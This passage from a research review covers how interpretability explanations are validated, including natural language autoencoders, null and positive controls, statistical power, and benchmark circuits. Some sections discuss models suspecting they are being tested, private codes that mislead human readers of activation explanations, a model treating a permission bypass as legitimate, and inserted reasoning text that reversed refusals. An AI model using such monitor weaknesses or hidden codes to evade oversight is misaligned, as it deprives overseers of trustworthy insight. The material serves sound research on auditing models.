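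Requiring an explanation to pass both tests keeps the null acceptance rate no higher than that of the stricter test. If passing either test were enough, the rate would be at least as high as that of the more permissive test, which was CKA in the Pythia experiment. However, requiring both rejects more good explanations. If each test accepts 90% of them and the results are independent, only 81% pass both.

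Researchers should therefore report the two scores and their acceptance rates separately, even if they also publish a combined score. They can then see whether an explanation failed because it lost information or because it made wrong predictions, and whether one of the thresholds was too strict. Even if an explanation passes both tests, other claims about it still need checking. For example, in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the labels of SAE features passed a test that rejected every null feature, but they did not always predict the effects of ablation.

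## Explanations of activations written in plain language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a short plain-language text, whereas a label for an SAE feature describes only one part of an activation. Nobody knows what the correct text would be, so the usual score measures how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the text. A text could score well because it describes the activation truthfully, but it could also score well because it repeats the input or contains false statements that the second model has learned to decode.

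### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at the AI company Anthropic. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it.
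2. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to an accurate rebuild, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original activation.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, as for SAEs. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. They train both copies on these guesses. This step alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the score rose.

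### What Anthropic claims for the score

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The technical paper claims only that explanations become more informative as the reconstruction score rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this on five tasks with known answers. Results improved on all five, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on a classification task). They acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks.

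Anthropic's researchers also warn that an explanation could score well on reconstruction without being readable or related to the activation's content. Their NLAs often invented details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the passage never mentioned. Deleting true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the score is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true. The researchers read explanations for themes, trust claims more when they recur at several tokens, and look for confirmation from other methods.

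Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to detect, among other things, when a model suspects that it is being tested. Real conversations serve as a negative control, since they should rarely arouse this suspicion. Anthropic reports that the explanations indicated it on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the activation might represent only how artificial the prompt looks, which would produce the same difference. The control shows that the explanations respond to something that differs between tests and real use, but not that this is a belief about being tested.

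Šekrst and Geld raise a similar objection to Anthropic's causal tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number but learned from its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. But the added vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may have responded as if someone had told it about a penalty. The edit might therefore have worked even if the original explanation had been wrong.

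### Starting from false explanations

Since an NLA starts from Claude's guesses, those guesses might determine what it eventually writes. In 2026, researchers altered the guesses and used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

In the first experiment, every guess included the added sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence, but it stopped completely within the first 100 of about 780 main training steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up space in a text of limited length without helping the reconstructor. In a second experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city.

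For the third experiment, Claude wrote guesses meant to be entirely false. The table compares the resulting NLA with an ordinary one. A claim counts as plausible if Claude Opus 4.8 judges it to be true of the text.

| Claude's guesses | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
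| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA trained on false guesses scored almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training removed the useless sentence about Carthage but not the false claims.

The researchers propose two explanations. The first is that a few true details account for most of the rebuild's accuracy. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything false. Earlier work had found that the paragraph about this word matters far more to the rebuild than the others. An NLA that started from only this paragraph of Claude's guesses reached 0.67.

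The second is that false claims can still carry information. When asked to lie about a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. This false claim still reveals that the passage is about a traditional craft. If Claude's falsehoods vary systematically with the text, the reconstructor can learn the pattern.

If the first explanation is right, the control contained some real information, and a stricter version would also misquote the last word. The experiment also used one small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often (64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true), but its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

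In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three models and found that explanations got worse in some respects as the score rose. The correlation between the score and an index of unsupported claims and writing faults was 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count claims.

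Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations contradicted the text or had no support in it. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. An explanation can apparently convey a lot about a text even if most of its claims are wrong.

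### Flipping single claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the score depends on individual claims. Dingeto changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how far the score fell. The score was

r = (similarity − chance) / (1 − chance)

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, and chance is the average similarity between a rebuilt activation and an unrelated one. Suppose chance is 0.50 and the similarity is 0.92, so r = 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. If changing "mirror" to "lamp" lowers the similarity to 0.91, r falls to 0.82. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold such as 0.05, so this claim would not count.

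Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an average r of 0.84, but only about 2% of its 1,517 specific claims were grounded. That share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with 0.10. Paraphrasing an explanation barely changed the score, while masking its content words made the score collapse. The score therefore depends much more on the general subject of the text than on specific facts.

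The 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. Reconstruction picked out a topic that the activation was known to contain only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%. Some facts may also be missing from the activation itself, since simple probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as they recovered the general subject.

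Dingeto also tried to train the verbalizer to make more grounded claims. The training reward rose, but the flip test showed no improvement because the verbalizer had only learned to present its sentences differently. In another test, an adversary replaced a true word with the false one that kept the score highest. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word, so a high score gives little protection against a deliberately misleading explanation.

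### Private codes between the two models

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they can end up using words with nonstandard meanings. If the verbalizer always writes "mirror" when the activation represents a lamp, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild that activation from "mirror". The score would be high even though the text would mislead human readers.

Dingeto looked for private codes, which are false claims that are still grounded, meaning that the reconstruction of the activation depends on them. Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. In the marketplace scenes, one code used a detail that the model had not yet read, so the claim could not have described the activation.

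The control for private codes replaces the reconstructor with an independent one that has never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of claims in the coded positions that were grounded fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse at reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that rewriting explanations did little harm. These results are evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a paraphrase of "there is a mirror" still mentions a mirror, so a code based on false content could survive it. Replacing the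 reconstructor is the more direct test, but Dingeto ran it only on small models with artificial text.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study with an extra objective that keeps chosen facts easy to read from its activations. With this objective, the codes disappeared in the artificial setting. On Pythia-160M, a verbalizer's claims about the chosen words were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the objective, but false grounded claims remained. The objective can be added to an already trained model, as it was here, but this requires further training, so it cannot help when the model's weights must stay fixed. It also covers only facts the researcher chose in advance.

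### Explanations that differ in one detail

An explanation should fit its own activation better than other explanations do, but this test is easy to pass when the others describe unrelated texts. Denamganaï used an NLA's own reconstructor to compare explanations. The correct explanation fit better than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It fit better than versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That margin could easily be chance, since it comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points.

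Besides having a small sample, the second result depends on Denamganaï's assumption that the original explanation was true and only the edited version contained an error. But NLA explanations contain many false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false explanations. In those cases, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to do better with the original.

Lek and colleagues ran a similar test in which a language model answered questions from the explanation alone. For a text such as "Alice lent Bob a book", the control was an explanation of "Bob lent Alice a book". The two texts share almost every word, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different, so an explanation that mentioned only a loan would do no better than the control. After a few hundred training steps, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as likely as the control did.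 The explanations therefore convey some specific information, even though single claims in them are unreliable.

### What the input alone can explain

Even a true explanation may reveal nothing about the model if it only describes the text the model read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods for this problem. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of an ordinary model. As a control, they gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, but no activations.

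The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the input-only control both averaged 64% accuracy, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the control did best, at 68%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, and answers based on that text were about as accurate as LIT's on most types of question. A method could therefore succeed on this benchmark by reading the input out of the activation and answering from its own knowledge.

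To separate what the two models had learned, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the model under study on these facts. Patchscopes and LIT then both scored zero on every attribute. In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer was trained on the invented facts, so a faithful description of the other model's activations should have scored zero. Instead, accuracy was 24 to 50% with Patchscopes and 12 to 45% with LIT. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, but the verbalizers' descriptions of the other model's activations could clearly include facts that only the verbalizers had learned.

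The result of an input-only control depends on which model reads the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when given natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations of its own activations than when given the text. The explanations contained information that Qwen could not report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the NLA had less to add for a strong reader.

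Bazzani and Mossing also found that accuracy on the book question fell later in training, even though reconstruction kept improving. Training may replace information useful to a reader with details more useful to the reconstructor.

### Models that hide a word

The best evidence that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can reveal more than the input comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's released verbalizers, without further training, to copies of four language models that had been fine-tuned this way. The secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow".

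The test compared copies of the same base model, each with its own secret word, on identical text that contained none of the three secret words. The explanations included the copy's own word at 12 to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was identical, this difference must have come from the activations. The control is well matched because the copies differ only in their secret word.

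The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues used invented facts that the verbalizer had never encountered, while "moon" is a common word that both models know. Torrielli and colleagues also used a newer method, and fine-tuning a model on a single word may make that word unusually prominent in its activations. Their experiment shows that an NLA can report something absent from the text, but not how often this happens in models without an implanted secret.

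### Predicting what a prompt edit will change

People often use explanations to decide why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, a project of Anthropic and its fellows programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help with this. If a feature of the prompt caused a behaviour, changing that feature should change the behaviour, so a good explanation should help someone predict the effect of the change.

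In one example, the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code. The function randomNum(max, min) returns numbers up to max + min − 1, but Gemma described max as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. The misleading parameter names caused this error, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers renamed them a and b.

An automated system found unexpected behaviours like this, mostly in real user conversations, and tested 5 to 15 prompt edits for each. From the results, Karvonen and colleagues built a set of claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each was about an edit the system had selected for testing.

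Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the control condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also use one of three tools for reading activations: an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the area under the ROC curve by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

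The tools' output sometimes led Opus to the right answer, but at other times it was misleading or left out what mattered. It usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which Opus could already see in the conversation, but rarely connected them. NLA output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues describe several limits:

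- The tools could only read activations. Changing the prompt or the activations would have come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict.
- Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.
- Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. Tools might do better on more complex behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader.
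- Anyone with access to the model could test these edits directly. In practice, people need interpretability tools most where no such test is available.

The failure may lie with the activations, the tools or the way Opus used the tools. Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar failure when they used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They could not raise accuracy by training longer or improving the NLA, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

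In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to the safety reports Anthropic publishes with new models. These reports sometimes use NLAs to support claims, for example that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it regarded the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the conversation.

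Supporters of NLAs often value them more for suggesting ideas than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore gave two older Claude models short descriptions of the behaviours in four of Anthropic's NLA case studies, leaving out the NLA's explanations and the causes. For every case, in at least 60% of attempts, the models' first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had suggested. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, a fair test of whether an NLA suggests useful ideas would compare its suggestions with guesses made without it.

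## Checking that the test can detect a real effect

A metric that scored every explanation zero would pass every negative control, but it would be useless. Before researchers treat a low score as evidence that something is absent, they have to show that the metric would have scored high if it were present. Otherwise, a failure like the one Karvonen and colleagues reported for interpretability tools is hard to interpret.

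A failed test is stronger evidence against a feature when the positive acceptance rate is higher. Suppose a researcher gives a feature a 50% chance of being real, and the test accepts 5% of negative controls. If the test also accepts 90% of positive controls, a failure multiplies the odds that the feature is real by 0.10 / 0.95, and the probability falls to about 10%. If it accepts only 10% of positive controls, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.95, and the probability stays at about 49%.

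Even a sensitive test can miss information in a form or place it does not measure, so Eftekharizadeh concludes only "not established" from a failure.

### Statistical power

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. For n measurements with standard deviation s, a test at the 5% significance level has 80% power to detect an average effect of about

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × s / √n

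With 25 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3, the smallest effect the test would detect 80% of the time is 0.17. A real effect of 0.08 would reach significance only about 27% of the time, and the researcher would need about 110 prompts to raise that to 80%.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six measurement failures that at first looked like findings in a study of how four open-weight language models decide to refuse harmful requests. In one experiment, Reblitz-Richardson inserted text excusing the request into the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B writes before answering, but none of seven refusals changed. Seven trials were too few to support the apparent finding that the model had already committed to refusing. If the text worked 35% of the time, all seven attempts would still fail about 5% of the time (0.65⁷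 ≈ 0.05). In a later experiment with texts of increasing strength, the strongest reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat.

Low power can also make two similar effects look different in kind by hiding the smaller one. When Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched requests, copying the whole activation changed a measure of refusal by 0.083, and copying only three dimensions related to morality changed it by 0.028. With 23 pairs of requests, the minimum detectable effect was 0.024, so both effects were detectable. With the 11 pairs in an earlier run, the minimum would have been about 0.034, and the smaller effect would have been undetectable. That earlier run had led to the conclusion that refusal relied on something other than the moral dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson now recommends comparing such effects by their ratio, here about a third, and reporting the ratio's uncertainty.

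On Llama-3.1-8B, copying activations changed the refusal measure erratically because the model already refused 83 to 100% of the harmful requests, leaving the measure little room to rise. The same intervention consistently shifted a measure of moral judgement, and this positive control showed that the copying worked. A power calculation on the saved data showed that no practical number of extra pairs would settle the refusal result.

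### A positive control below the threshold

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the direction that represents refusal lies within a three-dimensional "moral subspace", derived from texts about morality. The score for a direction d was

projection fraction = length of the part of d inside the subspace / length of d

which is 1 if d lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The negative controls were random directions with the same covariance as the activations. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last token before the model's answer, 95% of them scored below 0.557, which became the threshold. The positive controls were known moral directions, and they scored only 0.40 to 0.47.

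Directions known to be moral therefore failed the test for being moral. A refusal direction that scored 0.30 would also have failed, but that would not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

The cause was that activations at this token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, an estimate of the number of dimensions in real use:

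participation ratio = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

where the variances are those along the activations' principal directions. Ten directions with a variance of 1 each give 10² / 10 = 10. If one direction has a variance of 91 and the other nine have 1, the ratio is 100² / 8,290, or about 1.2.

At this token the ratio was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at the tokens of the request. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction has a projection fraction of about √(3 / 14.7) = 0.45 on any three-dimensional subspace, compared with about 0.05 in 1,000 dimensions. The known moral directions therefore scored about the same as a typical random direction, and no threshold could have separated them.

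Reblitz-Richardson treats such a position as invalid for this test and recommends measuring at another token or using a different measure. A low participation ratio suggests that the test may not work, but doesn't prove it. On GPT-OSS-20B the ratio was 12.8, but the positive control scored 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48, so the test could still work there.

The alternative measure also has limits. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo's refusal direction with its moral judgement direction at the same token and found a cosine similarity of 0.10, against a random threshold of 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation. But unrelated directions in such a narrow space often have a similarity that low, and a real similarity of 0.3 would also have fallen below the threshold.

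### Saturated controls

On Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance-matched random directions set a threshold of 0.92, so even a real moral direction would have to lie almost entirely inside the moral subspace to pass. The threshold was 0.36 on Llama and 0.26 on OLMo.

The cause was a few huge activation dimensions, like those that distorted Delisle and Tan's reconstruction scores. The largest dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, but only 1.4% in OLMo. Random directions with the same covariance as Qwen's activations therefore point mostly along that dimension, and their component along it is typically about √0.59 = 0.77 of their length. If the moral subspace also includes that dimension, almost every random direction falls largely inside it. Real directions become hard to tell apart for the same reason, and Qwen's directions for "ethics" and "moral" had a cosine similarity of 0.90.

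The remedy is to standardise each dimension before calculating either the real directions or the random ones:

standardised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

After standardisation, a dimension with a standard deviation of 50 and one with 0.5 both have a standard deviation of 1, so neither can dominate. Standardising raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama. (A ratio of 1.0 means that one dimension held nearly all the variance, so this figure presumably comes from a different sample than the 59%.) OLMo had no dominant dimension, and its verdict was the same with and without standardisation, which suggests that standardising alone does not produce the verdict.

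Standardisation did not fix the problem at OLMo's invalid position, where it lowered the threshold only from 0.557 to 0.52. No single dimension dominated there. The space was narrow because its dimensions varied together, and standardising does not change that.

Standardisation can also erase real differences in variance. In one test, the refusal direction scored 0.20 after standardisation, above the controls' 0.10. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the dominant dimensions instead, the direction scored 0.21, well below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. Where the two repairs disagree, Reblitz-Richardson trusts neither and advises changing the position or the prompt format.

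All of this evidence comes from one research programme, which established each failure on only one or two of its four models. Saturation follows from the arithmetic, so it should affect any model with similarly dominant dimensions, but nobody knows how often the other failures occur elsewhere. The list also includes only failures that Reblitz-Richardson caught. A similar error of scale in one of Reblitz-Richardson's papers went unnoticed until after publication, when a fresh rereading, not the calibration procedure, exposed it.

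### Planted signals

Researchers can also plant a signal of known size in the real model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimated the exponent at which a behavioural loss grows with distance, and found it was 2 in every direction tested. A broken estimator that always returned 2 would have given the same result. To rule this out, the researchers had first planted a direction along which the loss grew with the fourth power of distance, and the estimator returned 4.00.

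A positive control can fail, as one did in two of the four settings in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, so researchers have to check that the planted effect is there.

### Networks with known mechanisms

A more ambitious positive control is a whole network whose mechanism is known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Their main example is the program from Miller and colleagues' experiment, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. An MLP layer marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks:

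| Input | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: is this an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head: share so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The compiled network also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing. A sound test of necessity should classify the two working parts as necessary and the two idle layers as unnecessary, so one network provides both positive and negative controls.

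The main objection is that compiled networks do not resemble trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into fewer dimensions. A method might succeed on a compiled network only because the network's structure is tidy. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that compiled networks may not be realistic, and experimented with compressing them.

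Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, most of them from Tracr programs. Training rewarded three things:

- The network gives the right answer.
- Replacing the activation of a component in the circuit with its value on another input changes the output exactly as it would in the known program.
- Making the same replacement outside the circuit changes nothing.

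The last requirement was new, and without it, components outside the intended circuit also influenced the answers. The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinarily trained networks. When the researchers ablated the parts that a circuit search had rejected, the networks' accuracy also followed that of ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of Tracr networks did.

Gupta and colleagues then compared five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the networks. One method, ACDC, tests connections by intervening on them, while another, Subnetwork Probing, learns which components to keep. ACDC did clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on a handful of tasks had not distinguished the two. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and a gradient-based method, and concluded that the two methods were equally good on these tasks. But 16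 networks may be too few to detect a moderate difference, so that conclusion needs a power calculation.

The networks are very small and each runs a single algorithm, so success on them may not carry over to a language model that performs thousands of tasks. Gupta and colleagues argue that the benchmark can still expose bad methods, because a method that fails on such simple networks should also fail on large ones. Their own results weaken this argument. The strict training left the networks with unusually small gradients, which may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on ordinary networks. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), which also used Tracr networks, similarly warns that natural mechanisms may satisfy neither of the assumptions behind its test with planted interactions, which are that few interactions matter and that the list of candidates includes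 the right ones.

Even so, known circuits can reveal faults in a faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* altered the known circuits in ten InterpBench networks, replacing between one connection and 75% of the connections with others while keeping each circuit's size the same. The researchers then checked whether the circuit with the better score was also the one that agreed more often with the full model on new prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons between a known circuit and an altered one in which the circuit that agreed less often got the better score.

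| Ablation used for the score | Wrong preferences, range over ten networks |
|---|---|
| Values from other inputs | 0–9.3% |
| Averages | 0–15.6% |
| Zeros | 0–77.2% |

On one network, zero ablation led to the wrong preference in 72% of comparisons, and the preferred circuit agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. The comparison favours resampling, since the researchers also used resampling to measure agreement with the full model. But a 61-point gap is too large to dismiss as a disagreement over nearly equal circuits.

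### Ignoring noise and reacting to disruption

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) proposed MetaQuantus, a scheme for trained networks without a known mechanism. It tests metrics for saliency maps by adding noise to the image or to the network's weights. A metric's scores should stay about the same when the noise is too small to change the predicted class, and fall when it is large enough to change the class. MetaQuantus averages four numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows these numbers for two faithfulness metrics on ImageNet photographs, under one of the two kinds of noise. The last column is calculated for a metric that always returns the same score.

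| | Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness Correlation | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise: scores stay similar | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Small noise: ranking of explanation methods stays the same | 0.72 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Large noise: scores shift | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Large noise: scores fall | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, and none came close to a perfect average. Averages over both kinds of noise ranged from 0.48 for Faithfulness Correlation to 0.70 for Pixel-Flipping. After small noise, Faithfulness Correlation gave explanation methods the same rank only about a third of the time, no better than a random ordering of the three methods.

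The scheme also showed that the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel in an explanation map lies on the object, hardly reacts to disruption. Under one kind of noise, large disruptions lowered its score in only 2.6% of cases. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the objects fill so much of each picture that even a poor map often points to one.

The average is harder to interpret than its parts. A metric that always returns the same value detects nothing, yet it would score slightly higher than Faithfulness Correlation. The first number is also an average p-value, which is about 0.5 when noise moves scores up and down at random. Even a good metric would therefore usually score below 1.

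A deeper problem with requiring scores to fall after large noise is that the explanation method runs again on the damaged network or image. If the new map describes the damaged network accurately, a valid faithfulness metric should not give it a lower score. Hedström and colleagues themselves caution that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid.

### Editing models to create faithful explanations

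Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity compares real explanations with random ones, but when explanations are in plain language, random text is too easy to reject. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava solved this with Causal Diagnosticity, which edits the information stored in models. For example, they edit one copy of a model to identify Rihanna as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

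A metric's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the faithful explanation, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by adding new facts to the prompt and wrote the explanations to match. The table lists results for Qwen2.5-7B first, then Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step reasoning |
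|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Filler Tokens replaces the explanation with dots and measures how much less probable the model's answer becomes. Early Answering cuts the explanation short instead. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words contributed to the answer and to the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer, and records only whether the prediction is right. Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only metric that did significantly better than guessing on every task with both models.

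Such all-or-nothing scores often tie. When Zaman and Srivastava scored Filler Tokens only by whether the answer changed, its result for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.83 to 0.50. The coarser score lost a real difference that the metric had detected.

These results depend on whether the edits worked. To check, Zaman and Srivastava measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. They expected the faithful explanation in each pair to have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly all fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. CC-SHAP's results of 0.94 and 0.32 on analogies are hard to interpret because the supposedly faithful explanations may not have been faithful.

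The same check points to a weakness in the fact-checking task, where the edits did work. A metric that favored the lower-perplexity explanation would score close to 1 there, higher than Filler Tokens, without measuring whether the model used the explanation's reasoning. A stricter version of the task would match the two explanations for perplexity to prevent this.

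## Standards for accepting or rejecting a metric

After scoring their positive and negative controls, researchers need a rule for deciding from those scores whether to accept the metric. They are more likely to accept empty explanations if the rule is lenient, and to reject correct ones if it is strict.

### Decision rules and their errors

| Rule | A candidate passes if | Main error |
|---|---|---|
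| Fixed threshold | Its score exceeds a set number | Accepts empty candidates whenever they also exceed the number |
| Quantile of a null distribution | It beats, say, 95% of negative controls | Accepts about 5% of empty candidates, and real but tiny advantages |
| Gap over matched controls | The confidence interval for its advantage excludes zero | Accepts an advantage that comes from a trait nobody matched |
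| Several criteria at once | It meets all of them | Rejects good candidates that miss one |
| Independent test of consequences | A further prediction of the explanation comes true | Rejects good candidates if the test is insensitive |

Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits, uses fixed thresholds. It counts a circuit as sufficient if the circuit alone produces at least 70% of the full model's score. The circuit in the worked example passes with 87%. But if random circuits of the same size have an average faithfulness of 0.80, they score about 2.5 compared with the full model's 3.0, or 83%, and also pass. The framework's rule for necessity is safer because it includes a control. Ablating the circuit must lower the score by more than 10%, and ablating a random set of equal size must lower it by less than 5%.

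Candidates close to a threshold also take more experiments to judge. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, a circuit whose true faithfulness is 0.84 therefore needs about 100 times as many experiments as one at 0.75.

A quantile rule sets its threshold at a chosen quantile of the negative controls' scores. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) compared such a rule with a fixed threshold of zero on 400 negative and 500 positive test cases. The fixed threshold accepted 1 negative and 432 positive cases. A threshold at the 95th percentile of 140 separate negative controls accepted 21 negative and 458 positive cases. The ratio of the positive to the negative acceptance rate therefore fell from about 350 to 17, though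 the 350 is very uncertain because it depends on a single accepted negative case. The quantile rule is still better if missing a positive case is worse than following up a negative one.

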